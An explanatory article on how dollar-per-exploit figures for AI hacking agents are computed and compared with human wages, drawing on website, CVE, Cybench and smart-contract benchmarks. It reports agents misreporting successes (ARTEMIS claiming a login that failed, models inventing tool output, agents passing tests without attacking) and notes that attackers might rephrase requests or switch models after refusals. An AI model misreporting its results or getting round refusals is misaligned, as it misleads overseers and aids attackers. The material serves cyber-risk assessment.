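# Dollar-per-exploit comparisons between AI agents and human attackers: how the figures are computed and where they mislead

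## How a cost per exploit is computed and set beside a human wage

The cost per exploit is the average amount an attacker or security tester spends for each computer system flaw they manage to use. In 2024 researchers began to calculate it for AI agents, programs in which a language model operates a computer by itself, and to compare it with what a human expert would earn for the same work. Most comparisons have found the agents cheaper, by factors of about 3 to 20. People who assess cyber risk watch this ratio because cheaper attacks are likely to become more common. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, experts estimated the relative cost of each phase of past attacks to help find the stages where AI would remove an attacker's main obstacle.

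### Vulnerabilities, agents and runs

NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the code of software or hardware that, when exploited, harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. SQL injection, for example, is possible when a website copies whatever a visitor types into its login form straight into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of database code can then get in without a password. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues use "exploiting" a vulnerability to include both detecting it and carrying out the steps that take advantage of it.

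The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each flaw in its catalogue a unique identifier. The CVE Program's *Terminology* notes that "CVE" alone is ambiguous because people use it for the identifier, the record, the list and the programme. Here, a CVE entry means the record, which contains an identifier, such as CVE-2024-21626, and a short description of the flaw. A one-day vulnerability is public but still unpatched on the target, so an attacker can read its entry. A zero-day vulnerability is unknown to the defender. In benchmarks, "zero-day" usually refers more loosely to a known flaw whose description researchers withhold from the agent.

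An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a terminal or a web browser. The model proposes an action, the software around it carries the action out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. This software, including its prompts, tools and memory, is called the scaffold. A run is one attempt by an agent at one target. The same agent may succeed in one run and fail in the next, so researchers repeat runs and report two figures. The overall success rate is successful runs divided by all runs. Pass at 5 is the share of targets on which at least one of five runs succeeds, and it is always at least as high as the overall success rate.

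### How a provider bills a run

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a unit of text that can be a character, part of a word or a whole word. In English a token averages about four characters, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. Input tokens (the text sent to the model) and output tokens (the text it generates) usually have different prices. Some models also generate reasoning tokens that don't appear in the answer, and OpenAI bills these as output.

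The inference cost of a run is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price. For agents, input tends to account for most of the cost, because each turn of the loop sends the model the whole conversation so far, plus the latest web page or terminal log. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) measured an average of 347,000 input tokens and 1,700 output tokens per run with OpenAI's GPT-4. At the time, the price was $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, so an average run cost $3.47 plus $0.05, or $3.52.

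Price lists have since grown longer. As of late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Input still cached from an earlier request costs a twentieth of the normal input price, which lowers the cost of running agents because much of each request repeats the one before. Web searches cost $10 per thousand, and a session with an agent hosted by Anthropic costs $0.08 an hour plus tokens. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session with 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.58, or about $0.43 if 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache.

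### The basic formula

A run at $3.52 is not yet an exploit at $3.52, because only 40% of the runs in the one-day study succeeded. To get from one price to the other, researchers make a single division:

> cost per successful run = mean cost per run ÷ overall success rate

For the one-day study this gives $3.52 ÷ 0.40 = $8.80, which already includes the cost of failed runs. If someone makes *n* runs at a mean cost *c* and a share *p* of them succeeds, the total cost is *n* × *c* and the number of successes is *n* × *p*, so the cost per success is *c*/*p*. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression from probability. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success is 1/*p*. At 40% that is an average of 2.5 runs, of which 1.5 fail. Raising the $8.80 to allow for failures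 would therefore count them twice.

This calculation works only if the mean cost covers failed runs as well as successful ones. Failed runs tend to cost more because an agent can stop once it finds its exploit but otherwise goes on spending. In *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a comparison of coding agents on penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does), OpenAI's Codex agent with the model GPT-5 spent an average of $0.150 on scans that solved their task and $0.505 on scans that failed. The mean over all scans was $0.266. Those three averages imply that about 67% of scans succeeded, and dividing $0.266 by that rate gives about $0.40 per success. Dividing the mean for successful scans alone by the same rate would give only about $0.22.

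The earliest of the well-known figures comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). The paper bases its success rate of 42.7% on 75 runs but its mean cost of $4.189 apparently on only five, and it does not report how many of those five failed.

A pooled success rate also hides large differences between flaws. Erol and colleagues define their formula for one problem at a time, but the website study pools 15 flaws. GPT-4 succeeded in all five runs against the simple SQL injection and in one of five against an attack that covertly sends a script to the site's administrator. If every run cost $4.189, the first flaw cost about $4 per success and the second about $21. GPT-4 failed in all five runs on four of the 15 flaws. For a flaw that a model can never exploit, the formula of Erol and colleagues gives an infinite cost, which they consider the right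 way to show that the model can't do the task.

### The three Illinois studies of 2024

Three papers from a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which appeared in February, April and June 2024, began the practice of comparing such a figure with an expert's wage. Their experiments all used versions of GPT-4 and ran in sandboxes, copies of the vulnerable software cut off from real users. The ratios in the last column are recalculated from the two columns before it.

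| Study | Targets | Mean cost per run | Overall success rate | Cost per successful run | Human estimate | Human ÷ agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, Fang and colleagues | 15 | $4.189 | 42.7% | $9.81 | $80 | 8.2 |
| One-day flaws, Fang and colleagues | 15 | $3.52 | 40% | $8.80 | $25 | 2.8 |
| Zero-day flaws, Zhu and colleagues | 14 | $4.39 | 18% | $24.4 | $75 | 3.1 |

For the website study, the researchers built 15 sites, each with a vulnerability that ranged from plain SQL injection to one that required chaining two techniques. They gave the agent a browser, a terminal, a Python interpreter and six public documents on web hacking. In the prompt, they encouraged it to be creative and to try a new strategy when one failed, but did not name the vulnerability. The agent had ten minutes per run to reach a fixed goal, such as stealing private user information. It succeeded in 32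 of the 75 runs, and hacked 11 of the 15 sites at least once in five runs.

The one-day study replaced the home-made sites with 15 real flaws in open-source software. Fourteen had CVE entries. The other, taken from an academic paper, was a timing attack on shop databases, and thieves had used a form of it to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The agent was 91 lines of code. It received the CVE description of its target and almost always failed without it, so in Zhu and colleagues' terms it had help with detection and did the rest itself. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once in five runs, which gives the paper's headline figure of 87%.

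Zhu and colleagues tested agents without the flaw descriptions that the one-day study had provided. They used 14 web flaws that had all become public after the training data of their GPT-4 version ended. A planning agent explored the site and passed instructions to a manager agent, which chose among six specialists, including one for SQL injection. This team exploited 42% of the flaws within five runs. A run cost only a quarter more than in the one-day study, partly because the researchers stripped useless tags out of web pages before the model received them. The cost per exploit rose from $8.80 to $24.4, mostly because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

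All three papers use a human wage of $50 an hour. Their human costs differ only because the authors guessed different times for the work: five attempts of about 20 minutes each for a website, half an hour for a one-day flaw, and an hour and a half for a zero-day.

The researchers presented their figures as approximate. In the website study, Fang and colleagues call their estimates "rough approximations" that are "primarily meant to provide intuition for the overall costs". In the one-day paper, the numbers are "only meant to highlight trends in costs", and Zhu and colleagues say theirs do not reflect "the end-to-end cost of complete, real-world hacking tasks". Later citations have dropped these caveats and confused the units. *PentestChain* (2026), a paper on automated testing with free models, cites the one-day study for an agent that exploits 87% of flaws at $3.52 per run, "roughly 2.8×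 cheaper than human labour". But the 2.8 ratio is based on the $8.80 cost per success. At $3.52 per run the ratio would be 7.1, and reaching 87% took up to five runs per flaw. The introduction to the website study had already confused the two measures by giving $9.81 as the cost of *attempting* a hack, when that was the cost per success and an attempt cost $4.19.

These early studies are a poor guide to what agents cost now. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on ten tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark of real flaws in open-source C and C++ projects. Depending on the agent and its settings, the average task took between 1 million and 14.5 million tokens, compared with about a third of a million in the one-day study. The reported costs include failed runs. Using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent OpenCode solved all ten tasks for $8.58, or $0.86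 per success, while the agent Cybench solved five for $49.34, or $9.87 per success. Each agent ran each task only once, so the exact gap is unreliable, but an elevenfold difference between two agents using the same model is larger than any ratio in the table above. A task counted as solved when the agent produced an input that crashed the program, which is a proof of concept rather than a working attack.

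Papers still compare an agent's cost with a human's pay, though the dollar amounts have changed. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports $2.68 to $3.63 per confirmed finding on a deliberately vulnerable practice network. It compares the agent's total cost of $112.40 for its newest model with an assumed $1,200 to $2,400 for a junior tester, and calls the comparison "illustrative rather than definitive". *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compares the $59 hourly cost of one version of its agent, ARTEMIS, with a tester's annual salary of $125,034. This comparison covers only the cost of time, not the number of successes.

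### The full-cost equation

The Illinois figures have nothing in the numerator except tokens. Somebody who wanted exploits, and had to pay for everything it took to get them, would face a longer bill:

> agent cost per exploit = (inference + tools + setup labour + supervision + checking) ÷ confirmed exploits on the targets attempted

Tool costs are the charges beyond tokens, such as web searches, server time and software licences. Erol and colleagues already include charges like these in the cost of an attempt. Setup labour is the time people spend choosing the targets, building the scaffold and writing the prompts. Zhu and colleagues, for example, gathered five or six documents by hand for each specialist agent and adapted the prompt for each vulnerability, with details such as a user account. Supervision is the time people spend watching, restarting or steering the agent while it works.

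A claimed exploit has to be checked because an agent can report a success that didn't happen. ARTEMIS, for example, once reported a successful login with default credentials when the server had only redirected it to the login page. In the one-day and zero-day studies, the researchers did this checking themselves, and the agent's cost did not include their work.

Labour can easily cost more than tokens in a small experiment. At $4.189 each, the 75 runs of the website study cost about $314, which would pay for a little over six hours of an expert's time at the study's rate of $50 an hour. Eight hours of setup and checking at that rate would have raised the cost per successful run from about $10 to about $22 (recalculated here). An attacker who reuses one scaffold on thousands of sites has a very low setup cost per site, but the cost of checking grows with the number of claimed successes.

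The denominator counts only confirmed exploits, while the numerator includes the cost of every target attempted, even any that had no usable flaw. Every target in the three Illinois benchmarks had a usable flaw.

For the human the equation is shorter:

> human cost per exploit = (human hours × hourly cost) ÷ human successes

The human cost must also include hours spent on failed attempts. Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert succeeds nearly every time, so the cost of a success is the cost of the expert's labour on that problem. The one-day and zero-day studies make the same assumption without stating it. If the expert in the one-day study exploited only half of the flaws in the half hour allowed for each, a success would cost $50 instead of $25, and the agent's cost advantage would grow from 2.8 times to 5.7 times.

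## Failed runs, retries and the choice of denominator

The $25 human estimate in the one-day study is the cost of an expert exploiting one flaw once. The agent's $8.80, as Fang and colleagues computed it, is an average cost per successful run, and the 30 successful runs covered only 13 distinct flaws. All 75 runs together cost $264, or $20.31 per distinct flaw exploited (recalculated here). Counting distinct flaws instead of successful runs reduces the agent's cost advantage from 2.8 times to 1.2 times.

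The same choice of denominator arises in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026), which tests a tool that looks for flaws in JavaScript packages and writes exploits for them. Running the tool cost an average of $0.089 per package. The paper gives two costs "per valid exploit". The first, $0.084, is the average over the packages that the tool exploited, which leaves out the money spent on the others. The second, $0.050, is the total cost divided by the number of valid exploits. It is lower because one package can yield several exploits.

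### Stopping at the first success

Few attackers would pay for all 75 runs, because they would move on once they had exploited a flaw. To see what that saves, suppose that each run at a website succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the attacker gives up after five. The first run always takes place. The second takes place only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − *p*, the third only if the first two fail, and so on. The expected number of runs is the sum of these probabilities:

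> 1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)³ + (1 − *p*)⁴ = (1 − (1 − *p*)⁵) / *p*

If *p* is 0, each of the five terms on the left is 1, and the attacker makes five runs that all fail. The chance of exploiting the site within five runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. Dividing the expected cost by this chance gives *c*/*p*, which is the basic formula, so for a single site the limit on retries doesn't change the cost per exploit. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark of image-editing models, uses a similar calculation with a limit of four attempts.

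The retry limit matters when sites differ, because most retries then go to the hard ones. Of the three Illinois papers, only the website study allows the full calculation, because Fang and colleagues published its success rate for each flaw. GPT-4's success rate was 100% on two sites, 80% on three, 60% on one, 40% on two, 20% on three and 0% on four. If every run costs $4.189 and these rates are exact, the cost varies with the number of tries as follows (recalculated here).

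| Tries allowed per site | Expected runs | Expected sites exploited | Cost per exploited site | Cost of each additional site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 6.4 | $9.82 | – |
| 2 | 23.6 | 8.1 | $12.24 | $21 |
| 3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | $14.29 | $34 |
| 4 | 36.6 | 9.5 | $16.16 | $47 |
| 5 | 42.1 | 9.9 | $17.90 | $63 |

The first row matches the published $9.81, apart from rounding, and applies to an attacker who has an endless supply of similar sites and tries each one once. An attacker who has only these 15 sites and wants to exploit as many as possible pays $17.90 per exploited site, nearly half of it spent on the four sites that GPT-4 never hacked. An attacker who can't tell when a run has succeeded has to pay for all 75 runs, which cost $314, or $28.56 for each of the 11 exploited sites.

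In the last column, going from four tries to five costs $63 for each additional site, not far below the study's human estimate of $80. The agent's cost advantage over a human is therefore smaller for sites that take many tries than for the easy ones.

Fang and colleagues don't give success rates for each flaw in the one-day study, but their totals are enough to estimate a range for the cost of stopping at the first success. If an agent succeeds in *k* of five runs and every order of the runs is equally likely, the first success comes on average at run 6/(*k* + 1). Whichever way the 30 successes were divided among the 13 exploited flaws, an attacker who stopped after the first success on each flaw would have needed 34 to 40 runs on average, including ten on the two flaws that the agent never exploited. This gives $9 to $11 per exploited flaw, which makes the agent 2.3 to 2.7 times cheaper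 than the human (recalculated here). The original ratio of 2.8 therefore roughly holds, provided that the attacker can recognise a success.

These figures are imprecise because the agent had only five trials per site. For a site with one success in five, the 95% confidence interval on the success rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%, which puts the cost per success between $6 and $830. An agent that exploits a flaw in one run out of five on average would still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so it may be able to exploit some of the four sites where it never succeeded. Applying the reordering method to the website study gives $15.27 per exploited site instead of $17.90, because the method treats the 11 observed successes as certain.

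The $4.189 is uncertain too, because the five runs behind it could be single attempts or passes through all 15 sites. If they were single attempts, the average depends heavily on which sites Fang and colleagues chose. The table also uses the same cost for failed and successful runs. If failures cost 3.4 times as much, as they did for Codex with GPT-5 in *Baselines Before Architecture*, the $17.90 would rise to about $21, because a larger share of the runs fail when the attacker stops at each success.

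Retries aren't always available either. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, proposes cost per successful run as a standard measure. It recommends the measure for attackers who go after many systems and lose little when they fail. Against a single well-defended target, a failed attempt can alert the defenders or close off the route, so the chance of success in the first one or two runs matters more than the average cost.

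### How an attacker knows that a run has succeeded

Sometimes the agent's output is enough to show that the exploit worked, for instance when it contains the private records the agent was told to steal. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the target contains a secret string, the flag, and a program can compare the agent's answer with it. Many exploits leave no such evidence, so someone has to judge the run by hand, as Fang and colleagues did in the one-day study.

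An attacker who stopped a run when the agent first claimed success would often have no working exploit. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* includes 27 runs in which the researchers prompted models directly, without the software that normally checks their findings. They counted 104 false positives, almost four per run. In 39 instances the model had made up a tool's output. In others it took a failed command's error message as evidence of a flaw.

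An agent may pass an automatic test without carrying out the attack. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang revised their benchmark of web exploits to prevent this, as they describe in *CVE-Bench v2.0*. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of agents for penetration testing, recommends two checks. A cheap rule first discards the attempts that clearly failed, and then a model from a different family judges the rest. If the second check gives no consistent answer, the attempt counts as "unscoreable". Any human time spent confirming results is an additional cost.

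### Expensive failures and spending caps

In one of Irregular's challenges, the agent had to move through a network and exploit a one-day vulnerability. A successful run cost $7.15 on average, but the average over all runs was $40.18. With a success rate of 4.16%, each success cost $965. The average is so high because many failed runs used up everything they were allowed, here 1,000 steps. (A rate of 4.16% is also what a single success in 24 runs would give, so the $965 may rest on one lucky run.)

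Failed runs usually cost more elsewhere too, but the gap is smaller. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved scans in *Baselines Before Architecture* cost $0.435 and failed ones $3.474, a factor of eight. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) reports $0.073 and $0.357, but warns against concluding that high spending causes failure, since hard targets probably lead to both. The JavaScript tool described above shows no clear relation between cost and success.

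Leaving out failed runs distorts a cost figure more when those runs cost more than successful ones. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compares agents on a software task, computes its cost figures only over runs that completed the task. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, against 81,510 for the median completed one. The paper reports the cost of failures separately, on the grounds that a failed run delivers no work to attach a cost to. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to know what a finished job costs, but an attacker has to pay for the failed runs too.

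Spending caps are the obvious way to limit losses from failed runs. An invented example in *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, shows how much they can lower the cost per success. Each attempt has a 0.8 probability of finding a proof for $1 and a 0.1 probability of finding one for $100, and otherwise fails after spending $100. Counting failures, a success costs $23.11. Running two attempts in parallel and cancelling the other as soon as one succeeds lowers this to $10.02, because a quick success in one attempt cuts short an expensive search in the other. Stopping every attempt at $1 lowers it to $1.25 (recalculated here from the paper's probabilities). The paper's averages for successful outcomes only are $12 for one attempt and $8 for two, a much smaller difference than when failures are counted.

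In practice nobody knows the best cap beforehand, though it can sometimes be estimated from the data. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) measured how well agents reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel. At the paper's Medium setting, the most expensive success cost $14.30 and the most expensive failure $31.30, and failures ran for up to five hours. A limit of one hour per case would have cut off only two of the successes at Medium and none at XHigh.

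Without a cap, a single mistake can account for most of the bill. *Agentic Security* describes a scan that normally finished within an hour but once ran for six, because a tool kept investigating one parameter and nothing made it stop. The unit of the cap also matters. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), which asks agents to build exploits from patches to compiled programs, one attempt by Claude took 2.11 hours but only 102 calls to the model, so a limit on calls would have done little to limit the time.

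*CyberBinGym* also includes a group of flaws for which cost per exploit can't be calculated, because neither agent completed an exploit. These were type-safety errors, in which a program treats a piece of data as the wrong kind, and they were the most expensive flaws in the benchmark. An attempt cost an average of $53.76 with Codex and $30.12 with Claude. If the researchers dropped the group, the overall cost per exploit would leave out that spending and look lower than it was.

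### Refusals on Cybench

When Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on websites, OpenAI's public service did not block autonomous hacking. Many current models refuse such requests, at least for some accounts, and a run that fails because the model refuses costs very little.

In mid-2026, researchers compared the cost and success of recent models on Cybench, a benchmark of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. They ran each model three times on every challenge, for 117 runs per model, and capped spending at $2.10 per run for most models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to be the cheapest at $0.42 per solve, but it had refused 106 of its 117 runs (90.6%) and solved the other 11. The refusals kept its total bill so low that the cost per solve was small even with only 11 solves.

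Sol's success rate was 9.4% if refusals count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. Neither figure is a good measure of its ability, because the 11 runs it accepted were not a random sample. After OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, Sol solved 87.2% of runs. The researchers caution that other things besides the account status may have changed between the two dates. GPT-5.6 Luna, a sister model, fell from 79.5% to 72.6% over the same period. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs, so it had no cost per solve.

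The $0.42 figure is nearly meaningless for someone who needs a particular target exploited. If the model refuses that target every time, the cost per exploit is infinite, however cheap each refusal is. An attacker might instead obtain a verified account, rephrase the request or switch to another model, but the benchmark does not include the costs of doing so. *Agentic Security* treats attempts that the provider blocked as unscoreable, not as failures. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in the business rules of web applications, takes a similar approach in an experiment with larger budgets, leaving GPT-6 Astra unranked after it refused all 20 of its attempts.

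For every model, the Cybench cost per solve also appears to divide the cost of all three passes by the number of solves in one average pass. The published total for Claude Opus 4.8 is $94.58. If this covered a single pass of 39 challenges, the average would be $2.43 per run, which is above the $2.10 cap. The total therefore seems to cover all three passes, or 117 runs at an average of $0.81. A second benchmark in the same evaluation, on the investigation of attacks, supports this reading. DeepSeek V4 Pro's total of $71.82 would also break the cap if it covered a single pass of 31 questions, yet dividing it by the points from one pass gives exactly the published cost per thousand points.

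If the Cybench table follows the same method, its costs per solve are three times too high, and Sol's should be $0.14. The error would not change the ranking of the models, because it affects every row equally, but it would take away two thirds of the agent's advantage in a comparison with a human wage.

### Cost as a curve of success against budget

The Cybench researchers also replayed their logs with a lower cap, counting a run as failed if it had spent more than $0.80 before solving its challenge. GPT-5.5 still succeeded in 91.5% of runs, compared with 94.0% in the original logs, but Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.4% to 55.6%. The lower cap therefore widened GPT-5.5's lead from 19.6 to 35.9 percentage points. For Opus, raising the cap from $0.80 to $2.10 cost up to about $3 per additional solve on average, compared with at most $1.44 per solve under the lower cap (recalculated here).

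As with retries, raising the token cap lowers the average cost per success only as long as the additional successes cost less than the current average. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports curves of cost per success against token budget from the institute and Irregular. With a very small budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost falls as the budget grows, reaches a minimum, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that would fail anyway.

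A larger token budget can let a model solve more tasks while raising the cost per success. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens per run and might solve 30% with 50 million. If failed runs use their whole budget, each success takes about 40 million tokens at the lower limit and between 117 and 167 million at the higher one (recalculated here). About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Runs with the 50 million limit cost around $10 on average, and none cost more than $60.

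A larger budget doesn't always produce more successes. In the experiment with larger budgets in *Discovery or Memorization?*, eight models made 160 attempts and succeeded eight times, and five of those successes would have fitted within the benchmark's normal limits of 20 minutes and $5. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one of its models gained almost nothing on Cybench from a much larger token budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a cap that suited last year's model may be too low for this year's.

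AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are also the ones humans charge the most for. One of AISI's practice networks would take an expert about 20 hours, or $1,000 at the Illinois rate of $50 an hour. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A study with a cap of 10 million would have reported an infinite cost for the agent on this task, even though it was the one where the agent could save the most money.

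Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up on tasks that no model solves. A challenge still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is probably beyond the model, while one abandoned after $2 may only have needed a larger budget.

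## Which targets are counted: preselection, hints and hindsight

Outside a benchmark, an attacker also pays for runs against systems that have nothing to exploit. The prevalence, *q*, is the share of attempted targets that do have a usable flaw. If an attacker makes one run per target and the agent succeeds against a share *p* of the vulnerable ones, the overall success rate is *q* × *p*. At a mean cost of *c* per run, this gives:

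> cost per exploit = *c* / (*q* × *p*)

If every target in a benchmark is vulnerable, *q* is 1 and this is the same as the basic formula. The one-day study's $8.80 would rise to $88 if one system in ten had a flaw, and to $880 if one in a hundred did. The true cost would probably be higher still, because every run against a system without a flaw fails, and failed runs tend to cost more.

A low prevalence raises the human's cost too, because an expert who has to search the same systems spends most of the time on ones without a flaw. If systems with and without a flaw take equally long to check, the prevalence *q* divides both costs and cancels out of the ratio. The ratio changes if the human estimate covers only a flaw that the expert already knows about, or if the expert can quickly dismiss a hopeless target while the agent spends its whole budget on it. Prevalence also determines whether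 an attack is worth its cost, which a comparison with wages can't show.

### Filters and descriptions in the Illinois studies

For the one-day study, Fang and colleagues used only flaws that they could reproduce. This ruled out closed-source software, as well as open-source flaws with broken containers, unspecified dependencies or CVE entries with too little detail. Excluding the vague entries may have favoured the agent, because GPT-4 worked from the same entries and would probably have struggled with those the researchers couldn't use.

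When Fang and colleagues removed the descriptions of the flaws, the share that the agent exploited within five runs fell from 87% to 7%, or from 13 flaws to one. The runs were almost as long as before, with 21.3 actions on average instead of 24.3, so they probably cost about the same. On that assumption, the 75 runs again cost $264 in total but produced only one exploited flaw (recalculated here). At the study's rate of $50 an hour for an expert, the agent would be cheaper only if an expert needed more than 5.3 hours to find and exploit one of these flaws without a description.

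GPT-4 identified five of the 15 flaws without the descriptions but exploited only one of them. With the descriptions it exploited 13, so they seem to have helped with more than finding the flaw. Part of the gap may come from how identification was counted. A flaw counted as identified if the agent named it in any of the five runs, so the agent could have had very few attempts at exploiting it.

In the website study, Fang and colleagues tried their agent on about 50 live websites. They first excluded sites with only fixed pages or built from secure templates, then looked for older sites, which they expected to be poorly maintained. The agent found one flaw, a cross-site scripting vulnerability, which lets an attacker plant a script in a page that other people open. If the agent made one run per site at the $4.189 measured on the benchmark's home-made sites, the finding cost about $209, compared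 with $9.81 per success in the benchmark (recalculated here). Five runs per site would raise that to about $1,050. These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on a single finding. Even at one run per site, the 95% confidence interval on the success rate gives a cost between $39 and about $8,300.

A test like this measures only the product of *q* and *p*. If the agent was as good on live sites as on the home-made ones, about 5% of the selected sites had a flaw it could exploit. If it was half as good, about 9% did. The site with the flaw stored no personal information, so a thief would have gained little from it.

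### CVE-Bench with and without descriptions

Later benchmarks kept the same kind of selection. For *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) collected 40 critical flaws in free, open-source web applications and again dropped any they could not reproduce. They prepared a working exploit for every flaw, which typically took 5 to 24 hours, including setting up the application. They ran three agents with OpenAI's GPT-4o five times on each flaw, both with and without its public description.

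The best result within five attempts was 13% of the flaws (about five) without the description and 25% (about ten) with it. An attempt by one of the two stronger agents cost $0.80 or $1.70 without the description and $1.00 or $1.70 with it. Five attempts at each of the 40 flaws therefore cost $32 to $68 per exploited flaw without the description and $20 to $34 with it, depending on which agent achieved the best result (recalculated here). But the paper's introduction gives 13% as the best result *with* the description, which would make the second range $40 to $68. Either way, the description affects the cost much less here than in the one-day study, where removing it made an exploited flaw 13 times more expensive.

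One reason may be that the benchmark accepted any of eight outcomes as a success, such as stealing a database table or logging in as the administrator. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, did better without the descriptions because it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described. In a payroll application, for example, the CVE entry described an SQL injection in the page for payroll items, but the login form had one that was easier to exploit. An agent that follows the hint may therefore attack the harder flaw.

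### A sweep of 2,849 smart contracts

The most complete cost figure for targets without known flaws comes from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and handle payments, loans and trades without human involvement. A flaw can let an attacker withdraw money directly, so researchers can measure what an exploit is worth by running it on a simulated copy of the blockchain. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models, with up to eight attempts each per contract, together exploited 207 of them and took $550.1 million in simulated money. The researchers note that these results can't be used to calculate a profit, because they had selected contracts already known to be vulnerable.

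To estimate a profit, they ran agents on recent contracts with no reported flaws. They started with every contract deployed on the Binance Smart Chain between April 1 and October 1, 2025, and applied four filters. The last column shows the cost of one run on each remaining contract, at the experiment's average of $1.22 per run. The figures in that column are recalculated here, except for the last row.

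| Filter | Contracts left | Cost of one run on each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,437,874 | $11.5 million |
| Implements ERC-20, a standard for digital tokens | 73,542 | $89,700 |
| Traded at least once in September | 39,000 | $47,600 |
| Has verified source code that anyone can read | 23,500 | $28,700 |
| Has at least $1,000 available for trading on exchanges | 2,849 | $3,476 |

An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and another using OpenAI's GPT-5 each made one run on the 2,849 contracts. Both found two flaws, with exploits worth $3,694 in total. The first flaw, worth about $2,500, was in a function that should only have calculated a user's rewards but also credited the caller with new tokens every time it was called. The second was in a service for launching tokens, where anyone could withdraw the trading fees of a token whose creator had not named a recipient.

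With GPT-5, the whole sweep cost $3,476, or $1,738 per exploited contract. Average revenue per exploit was $1,847, leaving a profit of $109 each and $218 overall. The tester's salary in the ARTEMIS comparison comes to about $60 an hour, so the total profit would pay for 3.6 hours of work, and an afternoon spent on the filters and on checking the two exploits would use it up.

An attacker breaks even when the average revenue from an exploit equals the average cost of finding one. At $1.22 per run and $1,847 in revenue per exploit, one run in 1,514 has to succeed. In the sweep, one in 1,425 did. An agent that could exploit every vulnerable contract would break even if 0.066% of contracts were vulnerable, and one that missed half of them would need twice that share (recalculated here).

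The profit is so small that slight changes would turn it into a loss. Xiao and colleagues based the calculation on GPT-5 because it was cheaper than Sonnet 4.5, and a bill 6.3% higher would have eliminated the profit. Neither flaw alone would have covered the cost of the sweep. But the first exploit would have brought in nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available for trading, and the total profit would then have been about $16,700. With only two successes, the 95% confidence interval on the cost per exploit runs from about $480 to $14,400 (recalculated here).

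Comparing the agent's cost with human wages would have made the same sweep look excellent, even though it earned almost nothing. If a human needed 20 minutes per contract, the time Fang and colleagues assumed for checking a website for one vulnerability, the 2,849 contracts would have taken 950 hours and cost about $47,500 at $50 an hour. On that assumption, the agent was almost 14 times cheaper.

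### Whether $1,738 is an upper bound

Xiao and colleagues call the cost of their sweep a rough upper bound. Most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing. They argue that an attacker could skip many of these with better filters, based for example on patterns in the compiled code or deployment history. They also expect newer models to exploit more of the contracts and use fewer tokens.

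A filter lowers the cost per exploit if it keeps a larger share of the vulnerable contracts than of all contracts. A filter that discarded half of the 2,849 contracts and kept both flaws would have halved the cost to $869 per exploit and raised the total profit to $1,956. If it had also discarded the more valuable flaw, the attacker would have lost about $540 (recalculated here).

The bound covers only the bill for the model. It leaves out human labour and the large amount of starting capital that the simulation gave the agent for free. Competition is a further risk, because an attacker who arrives after a rival still pays for the run but finds nothing left to steal. Four days after the agent found the second flaw, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous security researcher rescued the money at risk from the first flaw, and it went back to its owners.

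The revenue per exploit is even harder to predict than the cost. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of the benchmark contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, for up to $4.6 million. Two of these contracts accounted for 92% of the money. The average is $242,000 per exploit with those two and about $22,000 without them (recalculated here). Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from one of the two, while GPT-5 took $1.12 million from the same contract because it drained fewer of the places where the flaw occurred.

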